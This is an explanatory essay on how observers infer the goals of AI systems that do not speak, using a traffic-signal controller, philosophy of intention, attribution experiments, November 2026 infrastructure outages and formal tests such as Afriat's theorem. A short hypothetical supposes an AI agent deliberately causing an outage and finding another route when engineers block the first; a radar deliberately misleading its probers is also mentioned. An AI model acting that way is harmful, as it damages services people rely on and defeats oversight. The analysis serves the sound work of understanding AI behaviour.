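# Inferring an AI system's intentions from its actions when it cannot speak

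## What does it mean to say that a silent machine intends something?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems set traffic signals, steer cars, run cooling plants or allocate electric power without producing a word. People still talk about what these systems are trying to do. A traffic engineer may suspect that a signal controller is trying to keep the busy road moving even if that delays everyone else, and a crash investigator may ask whether a car meant to turn. We can ask a person or a chatbot what they intended, then decide how far to trust the reply. With a silent system, the observer (anyone who tries to infer a system's goal, such as an operator, researcher, regulator or accident investigator) has to infer the goal from what the system does, and sometimes from what engineers can measure inside it. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what would count as a right answer.

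### A controller at a junction

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error against a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the method, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation, and selects an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that the agent seeks to maximise over time. The mathematics requires only a system that outputs one action among several and a procedure that adjusts it towards higher scores, so "selects" and "seeks" need not imply any psychology.

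Suppose an agent controls the traffic lights where a side street crosses a main road. The state is the number of cars waiting on each road, and the two actions are to give the main road or the side street a green light. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. It may be one line of code ("green to the longer queue") or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The states, the actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, which depend on how many cars leave and arrive, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

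The reward function assigns the scores. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. In this example, γ is zero to keep the arithmetic simple, so only the current step matters, and one green light empties whichever queue gets it.

For an observer, a goal is an outcome or score that predicts what the system does if we assume the system pursues it. There are two candidate goals at this junction. The all-cars goal is to release as many cars as possible in each step, so a green light on either road scores the length of the queue it empties. The main-road goal is to release as many main-road cars as possible, so a green light on the main road scores the same as under the all-cars goal, and a green light on the side street scores zero.

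| Main-road queue | Side-street queue | Best action, all-cars goal | Best action, main-road goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | main road | main road |
| 4 | 9 | side street | main road |
| 0 | 5 | side street | either |

An observer who watches for a few minutes while the main road has the longer queue will see the same lights under both goals.

Real controllers have the same parts and more of them. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for a junction in Kuwait, using a simulator and hourly traffic counts from the country's roads. In simulation, it cut the average delay per vehicle by 46% compared with a fixed-time controller, which uses preset green times, and by 34% compared with a vehicle-actuated one, which applies fixed rules to detector readings. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane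 Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), the agent sets lane markings as well as lights. It has 36 actions instead of two, because each of the four signal phases serves two approaches, and each approach can have any of three markings (4 × 3 × 3).

### Four things that "its intention" can mean

Suppose a city installs a trained traffic-light controller at a junction, and a shopkeeper on the side street complains that it intends to keep her street blocked. Suppose also that the contractor trained it in a simulator that rewarded it for letting cars through. Roadworks had closed the side street that month, so the simulated side street was empty and the controller learned to keep the main road on green. It still does this now that the side street is open.

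She may be talking about the purpose of the people who deployed the machine. The council wanted less congestion. That is a fact about the councillors, which she can look up in minutes and contracts, and it would be true even if the machine had never worked.

The reward is a number that a program computes during training, and it is rarely the same as the purpose. *C²T* (2026), a paper on coordinating signals with vehicles, calls the usual reward a "handcrafted congestion proxy". A common version subtracts the vehicles flowing out of each approach from those flowing in, adds up the differences and negates the total. The reward in *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* is cruder. It is +1 when throughput rises after an action and −1 when it falls, so one extra car earns as much as twenty. These are proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for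 what the designers want. The reward may also be absent from the finished product. The controller at the shopkeeper's corner can run for years without anyone computing its reward again, and its behavior there no longer earns the best score.

Her complaint may also be about behaviour. The main-road goal now best predicts what these lights do, though nobody on the council wanted it and the contractor never wrote it down. Even so, her version goes too far. An intention is the state of the world that a system's choices are directed at bringing about, as distinct from a side effect or an accident. The blocked street is a side effect, because the lights would behave the same way if the shoppers' cars vanished overnight. Human cases are not always so clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses someone who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping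 after learning that the water is poisoned. On that account, the pumper poisons the inhabitants intentionally but neither intends nor desires the harm.

Finally, she may mean that the controller contains a representation of a goal, a state that stands for the outcome and drives the choice of action. The controller need not contain one to behave as if it had the goal. The one-line program that gives green to the longer queue does exactly what the all-cars goal predicts, but it only compares two numbers, and nothing in it stands for cars released.

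### The intentional stance

The classic defence of the behavioural reading is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) explains that "intentional" here comes from "intentionality", philosophers' term for the way mental states are about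 something, and does not mean "on purpose".

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense, and that being a believer involves nothing more. On this view, whether a goal is rightly ascribed depends on how well it predicts behaviour. At the junction, the observer assumes that the controller believes its detectors and has the all-cars goal, and so predicts a green for the side street when nine cars wait there and four wait on the main road. If the main road repeatedly gets the green instead, the main-road goal is the better ascription. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) reason in the same way about a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. They apply the idea to AI through a world model, meaning what a system in effect takes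 to be true about how its surroundings respond to its actions, without claiming anything about how the system really works inside.

Dennett considers the objection that, on this account, everything would have intentions. One could describe even the lectern in his lecture room as a rational being that wants above all to stay where it is. He answers that this description yields no prediction that was not already available. The fixed-time controller fails for much the same reason, since its timetable already predicts every change of the lights and describing it as having goals adds nothing. A large trained network is a better candidate because it has no timetable, and reading its millions of numbers is a poor way to predict what it will do when four cars are waiting on one road and nine on the other.

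The thermostat is a harder case and more like the junction controller. Dennett grants it a few minimal beliefs and desires, then points out that the same mechanism, wired to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about heat only because of what someone attached it to. Likewise, if the junction controller's two inputs were connected to water gauges and its output to a pair of valves, the policy that "wanted" to release cars would drain the fuller tank. An observer's statement that it wants to release cars is therefore true partly because of the wiring. Dennett thinks that richer senses and more varied actions tie a system more tightly to one environment, and that the difference between thermostats and people is one of degree, though very large.

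*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes the intentional stance to imply, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett rejected this view in 1981. He wrote that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". He argued that Martians who could compute the motion of every particle on Wall Street, without attributing beliefs and desires to anyone, would still miss a real pattern. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements or vocal sounds, and the market responds to all of them in the same way.

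He concedes that two rival interpretations may predict about equally well and better than any other, in which case no further fact settles which is correct. We can concede this too early, when the interpretations are tied only on the behavior recorded so far. A log in which the main road always had the longer queue fits both goals at the junction, but the policy also determines what the lights would do if the side street had the longer queue. Observing the lights on an afternoon when that happens could show which goal fits better.

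### Intention as an inner state

The rival view is that beliefs, desires and intentions are real states inside the agent that cause its behaviour, so successful prediction is at most a sign of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this view about belief, which is called representationalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a demanding version from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On Fodor's version, a theory credits a system with beliefs and desires only if it posits states that have content that can be evaluated (as true or false, for example), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of common sense, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want.

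One argument for treating intention as an inner state is that a person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no behaviour for the intention to consist in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases helped make the mental-state view the orthodox one. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe reject it and treat intending to do something as already being in progress toward doing it. If the orthodox view is right, a controller could in principle contain a plan for traffic conditions that have never occurred, and the plan would not appear in any log.

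However, it seems odd to deny that a being has beliefs merely because nobody has looked inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps off a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It is natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. Behavioural accounts allow this, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on some of them a simple reinforcement learning agent has beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goal. On those accounts, the junction controller would also have beliefs.

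Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both the inner-state view and the behavioural view. Against the first, they argue that different systems can realise one goal in radically different ways, and that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse, for example, can learn to search for cheese while registering only that it is after something yellow. Against the second, they ask how specifically to describe the goal, since the mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong when the candidate goals are definite, since anyone can check whether the all-cars goal or the main-road goal predicts the lights better. But the problem of how specifically to describe a goal remains at the junction, because "release cars" and "bring down the detector's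 count" predict the same lights until a detector fails.

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a middle position. He argues that the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, just as the success of explanations citing gravity is evidence for gravity, but that this success does not define agency. This view suits an observer because it lets behaviour support a claim about goals while allowing later findings inside the system to overturn it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. An operator who only wants to know what the lights will do tomorrow can leave the matter open, but that is harder for someone who wants to know whether the controller has a plan it has not yet acted on.

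### Two ways of being silent

Speech reveals very specific goals. Dennett asks how anyone could ascribe to a creature that cannot speak the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He thinks a person's unforced word is the best evidence there is, but adds that speech can mislead because it obliges people to state desires more exact than the ones they started with. When a machine is silent, an observer should expect to infer its goals only coarsely.

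Some systems never had any language. The junction controller takes in two counts and outputs a choice of light, so it has no unspoken explanation for an observer to recover.

A language model that controls the same lights can, by contrast, produce explanations, but the operator may not have stored them, the vendor may not release them, or there may be reason to doubt them. List reports the objection that such models give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts, so their words may not reflect stable inner states. The words are still some evidence, which an observer can compare with the model's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe software agents, built around a language model, that keep their observations and goals as English sentences in a memory file. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and anyone with access to the file could have read this before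 any invitations went out.

### What an observer may have to go on

Often the only evidence is physical effects, which depend on both the controller's actions and its circumstances. The shopkeeper sees forty cars stopped in her street at five o'clock. The main-road goal would explain them, but so would the all-cars goal combined with either a broken detector on her side or traffic from a football match.

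A log of actions removes part of the confusion if it records the state along with each action. A list of green times is of little use without the counts the controller received at each moment. With both, an observer can check each candidate goal against each decision, and can tell a controller that ignored nine waiting cars from one whose detector reported none. Even a good log covers only the situations that arose. Bellot and colleagues show that such records narrow down what a competent system will do in new surroundings but do not always determine it.

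Experiments create the missing situations. An intervention is a deliberate change to a system's surroundings, inputs or internals, made to see how its actions change. At the junction, an experimenter could send a convoy down the side street while the main road is quiet, or feed the software invented counts of four and nine with no cars present. If the controller responds to invented counts as it does to real ones, its response immediately distinguishes between the two goals.

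The developer, and anyone the developer gives access, may also be able to inspect the program, the network's adjustable numbers, and its activity as it makes a choice. For the one-line controller, this is enough to settle any question about its intentions. In a large network, the activity isn't labeled, so researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read chosen facts from it.

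## Can people tell by watching what a machine is trying to do?

Most people who deal with a silent system have no log of its decisions and no access to its program, so they form an opinion of its intentions from what it does or what happens around it. They do this quickly and often agree with one another, but speed and agreement don't make them right about a machine.

### Shapes with motives

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people. In a typical story, the large triangle bullies the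 other two, who escape while it smashes up the house.

The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no intentions, but Heider and Simmel had arranged their movements, so a student who saw a chase was arguably recognizing something a person had put there. Another group watched the film backwards. Most of them also saw the shapes as people with motives, although nobody had planned a backwards story, and their accounts agreed less with one another than the first group's did.

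Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) that such judgements can be very orderly. Their participants watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked places, and were told to think of it as an intelligent alien with a goal. The film stopped at various points, and participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each place. The researchers compared these ratings with a model that infers the goal by calculating how probable the observed steps would be if the dot were taking a sensible route to each place. If the dot passes an open gap leading straight to one of the places, for example, it is probably not going there. The best version of the model correlated with participants' average ratings at above 0.9. A cruder rule that used only the latest step did nearly as well at first, but did worse when participants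 had to judge where the dot had been heading earlier.

This is good evidence about how people reason. It is weaker evidence about whether they would be right about a trained machine, because the dot had no goal of its own to check their answers against. The method also assumes that the agent can see the relevant facts and plans sensibly. Both assumptions usually hold for a person crossing a room, but they can fail for a junction controller if its detector is broken or its training left out the side street. Someone who watches such a controller keep nine cars waiting on the side street, and reasons as Baker's participants did, will conclude that it prefers the main road.

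### Watching a machine learn

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine participants videos of an actual reinforcement learning agent learning to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of 16 or 64 squares. Five of the participants had some background in reinforcement learning. The agent has to reach the exit without falling into a hole. It keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each move from each square, and it updates the table after each step. Participants imagined that they were the agent's teacher but could not intervene. They thought aloud as they watched, prompted to say what was going on in the agent's brain and why it was doing what it was doing.

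The researchers extracted 264 statements and sorted them into themes. Fifty were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. Only about 9% of the statements were about goals, but the researchers had asked participants to talk about the learning process, so this doesn't show that people seldom attribute goals.

Some of the statements were wrong. One participant thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though nothing in the reward mentioned safety. This is a reasonable prediction, because an agent that falls into a hole doesn't reach the exit, but it is wrong about the reward and would mislead anyone who relied on the agent to be careful where carelessness carried no penalty. Another participant said the agent was trying to avoid the ice, which, taken literally, is the surface it has to walk on. Others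 described it as talking to itself about the tile where it had just been, or pondering whether to take the third row, but the agent is a table of numbers and does neither. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that participants may have attributed too much deliberate strategy to the agent, and admit that the human-like figure on the screen and the word "brain" in the question could have encouraged this.

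A follow-up with 34 people replaced the figure with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that pushes a box of medication across a table. Participants gave 816 answers containing 1,105 separate statements. Their ratings of how much each robot had learned followed the true learning curves, with the cleaning robot improving faster early on and the arm catching up later. In the early clips, some participants thought the robot was trying to learn about its surroundings, but almost none thought so by the last clips. One participant said the arm wanted to place the box safely "for the patient", but the patient existed only in the cover story, and the arm's reward depended on distances and on delivery.

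But the participants in the follow-up had read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards before they saw any video. So the experiment shows that people can judge progress towards a goal they already know, but not whether they would have discovered that goal by watching. Neither experiment scored participants' guesses against a list of alternative goals.

### Five days in November 2026

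In all these experiments, people had something on a screen to watch. In November 2026, many Americans, including a cabinet secretary, inferred from a series of failures that an agent was involved, though nobody had seen one.

The outages began on Thursday 12 November, when Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and many connected services failed. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) puts the number of users cut off from their inboxes at 450 million. On Friday, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs aircraft between airports. The government ordered a nationwide ground stop, which kept planes from taking off until 8:15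 p.m. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase's systems were down for hours, delaying payments and online banking. Some of the software used by United Airlines pilots also failed for half an hour.

That evening Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a Fox News host, "I believe that it's the SI," using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". He had heard this from a technology industry contact whom he would not name, according to *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the contact's theory, slower systems could fail because they cannot cope with the pace of self-repairing, code-writing software. In the same interview Mullin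 said with "98% certainty" that this was no cyberattack, and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". His explanation was a side effect of fast software, but the headline above Lichtenberg's article described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

On 13 November, before Microsoft had published a cause, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and prominent critic of AI, wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that nobody would be surprised if the outage came from code written by AI. In *What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), he paired the ground stop with a news report from three days earlier that the FAA was introducing an AI tool for planning flight routes nationwide. By 17 November, he was claiming in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026) that AI "appears to be partly responsible". He told Lichtenberg that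 he doubted the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had fully investigated the incidents.

Greenwood (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same events in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*. Based on the evidence available by 17 November, Greenwood judged that AI was unlikely to have directly caused the ground stop.

### What the organisations found

Microsoft's first explanation changed within days. Deutscher reported two bugs in its network software, one unnoticed for three months and the other new the day before the outage. Microsoft's final report, dated 20 November (Microsoft, 2026), describes a single hidden defect in Windows, specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used. Three simultaneous conditions exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateway servers, and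 North American use was at its daily peak. The service could normally have coped with all three, but with the defect present, servers stopped responding. *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage* (Price, 2026) puts the share of servers affected at more than 80%. Microsoft had introduced the bug in July, and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved.

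The ground stop is better documented, and more parties may be to blame. The FAA reported roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its ageing equipment. Its early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites. On 30 November, L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker had already said that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that the head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that a contractor trying to fix a network problem had inadvertently triggered the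 ground stop. On 2 December, the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed poor network monitoring and an incorrect router configuration that had sent data round in a loop. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which disputes his claim that it failed to hand over test logs.

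Chase gave the least detail. It blamed a software bug in hardware on its premises. Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reported that the bank had transactions back to normal by Monday evening. An FBI official traced the failure to software the bank had released earlier that day.

Marcus's doubt about candour deserves some weight because Microsoft sells AI products and wrote the report on its own failure. The doubt is weaker for the ground stop, where the contractor, the router's maker and the government have all been trying to blame someone else. L3Harris, now facing an investigation, would have had a strong reason to mention an AI system if one had touched its routers, but it pointed to an incompatibility instead.

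### Three different claims

People who said that AI was behind the outages could have meant that AI contributed indirectly, that an AI system took the action that set off a failure, or that an AI system meant to cause one. Each claim needs different evidence.

The indirect claim has the most support. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and administrators have to install the fixes. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner on the "enormous pressure" to patch these flaws immediately, often all at once, on systems not built for that pace. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the disruptions to patching on a much larger scale than before. The best example may be the outage of a classified National Security Agency network on 17 November, which few members of the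 public noticed. *Is AI Breaking the Machines That Run America?* (Hartmann, 2026) reports Clayton's explanation that the agency had been patching flaws in the programming language PHP and some systems did not come back up.

To establish the indirect claim for a given outage, an investigator would need the record of the change that triggered it, and would have to show that the change fixed a flaw an AI had found or contained code an AI had written. The investigator would also need to consider whether people would have made the same change as quickly without AI. The patching explanation doesn't fit the ground stop well, since published accounts trace it to a router installation and a move from copper to fibre. Microsoft's defect dates from July, and the company has not attributed it to a security fix. Chase's software release could have contained any kind of change. A claim about the whole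 wave would instead need a count of outages before and after AI tools began finding flaws in bulk.

The main evidence that an AI acted would be a log entry showing that, shortly before the failure, an AI system issued an instruction from an account with permission to change the affected equipment. Ideally, engineers would then reproduce the failure with the instruction and find that it doesn't occur without the instruction. The timing that caught Marcus's attention is much weaker evidence. The FAA's new tool plans routes for aircraft, and someone would have to show that it could affect the routers that carry the agency's data.

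Plenty of software acted during these outages. As Microsoft's servers dropped out, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere, and the FAA's network repeatedly made its thousand connection attempts. A fixed rule for moving traffic, or a loop that keeps sending the same data, predicts all of this as fully as a timetable predicts a fixed-time signal, even though the word "attempts" can suggest determination.

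Showing that an AI intended an outcome takes more evidence than showing that it acted. A coding agent that installs a faulty fix and brings down a bank has acted, but the outage is an accident. To show that the agent meant to cause it, an investigator would need signs that its choices depended on whether they would lead to an outage. For instance, it might have passed over equally easy actions that would have left the bank running, or found another way to cause the outage when engineers blocked the first. An AI cannot cause an outage on purpose without doing something, so the claim that it intended the outage can never be more probable than the claim that it acted, however frightening the effects are.

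### How much a dramatic failure proves

Failures this large need not have an unusual cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI's own action sets off 1 in every 1,000 major outages and ordinary faults cause the rest. Suppose too that some alarming feature, such as sudden nationwide spread, appears in 90% of the outages that AI sets off and in 10% of the others. The feature is then nine times as likely in an outage set off by AI, but AI still sets off fewer than 1 in 100 of the outages that have it.

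Out of 100,000 major outages, AI would set off 100, and 90 of those would have the alarming feature. Ordinary faults would cause 99,900, of which 9,990 would have it. So of the 10,080 alarming outages, AI would be behind 90, or about 0.9%. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

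1/999 × 9 = 9/999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%

The alarming feature makes the AI hypothesis almost nine times as probable as before, but still very improbable. The odds would be even only if the evidence were 999 times as likely under the AI hypothesis as under the alternative.

Nine is probably too high for the events of November. Only a few companies provide most cloud computing, so a small fault at one of them can reach millions of people at once, as Kitson's article points out. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Lichtenberg also cites, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that we should expect serious failures in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Hanson recalls a precedent in the FAA's own network, a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights. Government investigators traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor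 of L3Harris.

Three big failures in five days would be stronger evidence than one if each were an independent sign of the same cause, but they were also easier to notice together. United's half-hour problem affected fewer than 150 flights and might have attracted little attention in another week. Marcus at first included trouble at the railway company Amtrak in his list, then found it was separate.

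A reasonable critic would object most to the prior of 1 in 1,000. With a prior of 1 in 20, the same evidence would give about 32%. The prior ought to rise as companies give AI agents more authority over their systems, and nobody has good statistics on what it should be now. For the indirect claim, the prior is surely much higher already, given how much code AI writes and how many flaws it finds. A person can therefore consistently think that AI probably had some part in one of the November outages and that an AI is very unlikely to have intended any of them.

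More specific evidence could overcome even a very low prior. A log showing that an AI agent sent commands to the router in El Dorado seconds before the flood might be thousands of times more likely if the agent had triggered the flood than if it had not. Mullin's contact offered a theory of how that might happen, which is a reason to look for such a log.

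## How can an observer tell that a system pursues any goal at all?

Heider and Simmel's students saw motives in moving triangles, so an observer's impression is not enough to show that a machine pursues a goal. Formal tests use a record of the system's actions. The oldest comes from economics, where researchers could see what shoppers bought but not what they wanted.

### Choices that contradict one another

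The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another costs no more shows that they like the first at least as much as the second.

Suppose the junction controller has five slots of green time to divide between two long queues. In the morning, a main-road car uses one slot and a side-street car uses two, because parked vans slow the side street. In the afternoon, the vans are on the main road and the figures reverse. Slots per car act as prices, and the cars released are the goods. With the main road first, the prices are (1, 2) in the morning and (2, 1) in the afternoon.

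| Cars released (main, side) | Cost in the morning | Cost in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 3) | 7 | 5 |

If the controller releases (1, 2) in the morning and (2, 1) in the afternoon, no fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that rises with every extra car from either road can explain both choices. In the morning, (2, 1) would have used only four slots, leaving one for another main-road car, so the function must score (1, 2) above (2, 1). By the same reasoning, the afternoon choice requires the opposite ranking. The test needs the condition that every extra car raises the score, because a function that gives every outcome the same score would fit any choice.

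If the controller instead releases (3, 1) and then (1, 3), its choices don't contradict each other. Each would have taken seven slots at the other time of day, so the controller never rejected either one when it was available.

Longer records need a general method, which Sydney Afriat supplied in 1967. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a modern statement of the theorem. Take any finite list of prices p and choices x. Some utility function that rises with every good makes each choice the best affordable one if, and only if, there are numbers u and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

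u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t)

Here p_t·x_s is what choice s would have cost on occasion t, u_t is the utility of choice t, and λ_t is the value of a little extra budget on that occasion. The contradictory record gives the inequalities u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive. The other record gives u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁, which hold when u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

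The solution also gives a utility function that fits the record. To score an outcome x, compute u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t) for each occasion t and take the smallest result. In the consistent record, this means finding how many slots the outcome would need in the morning and in the afternoon, then subtracting five from the smaller number. Both (3, 1) and (1, 3) score zero, and no outcome achievable with five slots on either occasion scores higher. Other solutions give different utility functions, some of which rank (3, 1) above (1, 3) and some below.

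Passing the test therefore means only that some goal fits the record. The controller's record passes even though neither the all-cars goal nor the main-road goal explains its morning choice of (3, 1), since both would have released five main-road cars. The test also requires the trade-off between the two roads to vary. If the vans had never moved, the controller would have passed however it used its five slots.

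### A radar's purchases

An observer can study an enemy radar only through its emissions. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) uses Afriat's theorem to test whether such a radar is "cognitive", meaning that it chooses its settings to maximise some utility within limits.

In one version, the observer flies several drones and the radar divides its time among them. The goods are the shares of time the radar's beam spends on each drone, as estimated by a detector on board each drone. A drone's price is how precisely the radar can already predict its movements, which the observer controls by flying it more or less erratically. The radar's budget is a cap on average precision across the drones. In another version, there is only one drone. The prices are the strength of its manoeuvres in each component of its motion, and the goods are how accurately the radar's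 chosen pulse shape lets it measure each component.

The shopping analogy is weak here because an economist can look up a shopper's budget, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues have to assume what limits the radar. If a real radar worked under some other limit, it could fail the test even while pursuing a goal well.

The method worked in simulation when measurements were exact. The researchers sent 50 randomly chosen signals to three radars, each maximising a different utility function, and all three passed the test. A radar that responded at random failed with high probability.

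Even small measurement errors can create contradictions when the radar is in fact maximising something. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest allowance that removes every contradiction when added to the inequalities. They then simulate the measurement noise many times to find out how large an allowance noise alone could require. If no more than, say, 5% of the simulations require an allowance at least as large as the observed one, the observer concludes that the radar is not maximising anything. Provided the observer knows the statistics of the noise, this procedure wrongly rejects a genuine maximiser at most 5% of the time.

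The opposite error is to conclude that a radar has a stable goal when it has none. In a simulation with three drones, 20 rounds and fairly noisy measurements, the test made this error every time when the observer picked prices at random. The researchers therefore had a computer search for better prices. It nudged all 60 prices up or down at random, estimated the error rate for those nudges and for the opposite ones, and moved the prices in the better direction. After 200 repetitions, the error rate had fallen from 100% to about 20%, with the other error still limited to 5%. Prices are informative when an inconsistent system's budget would often have allowed the choices it made on other occasions, because only then can its choices contradict each other.

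An error rate of 0.2 is still high, and it applies to a simulated radar whose preferences change at random in every round. The calculation also assumes that the radar isn't deliberately responding badly to confuse whoever is probing it. A record may fail only narrowly, so Krishnamurthy describes several ways to grade failures. One is to find the largest share of choices that are all consistent with each other, which is half for the contradictory record at the junction.

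A more basic problem is that a machine without a goal usually follows a rule rather than acting at random, and a rule can produce perfectly consistent choices. A fixed-time controller that always gives each road half the green time would release, on average, 2.5 main-road cars and 1.25 side-street cars in the morning, and the reverse in the afternoon. A system maximising the product of the two counts would do exactly the same, so the controller passes Afriat's test even though it has no goal.

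### A goal or a plain rule?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a direct mapping from inputs to outputs does, and a device if the mapping explains it better.

Suppose that an observer logs the junction controller in ten situations with different queues, and the longer queue gets the green light every time. One possible rule is a table with a separate entry for each situation. If the observer knows nothing about the entries in advance, each light has a probability of one half, and the whole record has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Under the all-cars goal, with a 5% chance of a slip at each decision, the record has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That is roughly 600 times as high, because only the goal lets the observer predict the light in situations not yet seen.

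Orseau and colleagues tested whether the moves of a triangle in a small grid world, with walls and four coloured balloons, were better explained by a device or an agent. A device reacts only to what is in front of the triangle and to its last move, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent seeks one of the balloons and usually makes a best move towards it. The researchers started from even odds, averaged over all the rules for the device and all the goals and error rates for the agent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each explanation was given the triangle's moves.

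| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to a balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to a different balloon, because the clumsy triangle reached its balloon despite a long and difficult path. The random walk shows a weakness of the method. Neither the goal explanation nor the device explanation fits it well, but the method has no third option, so it selects the device explanation by default.

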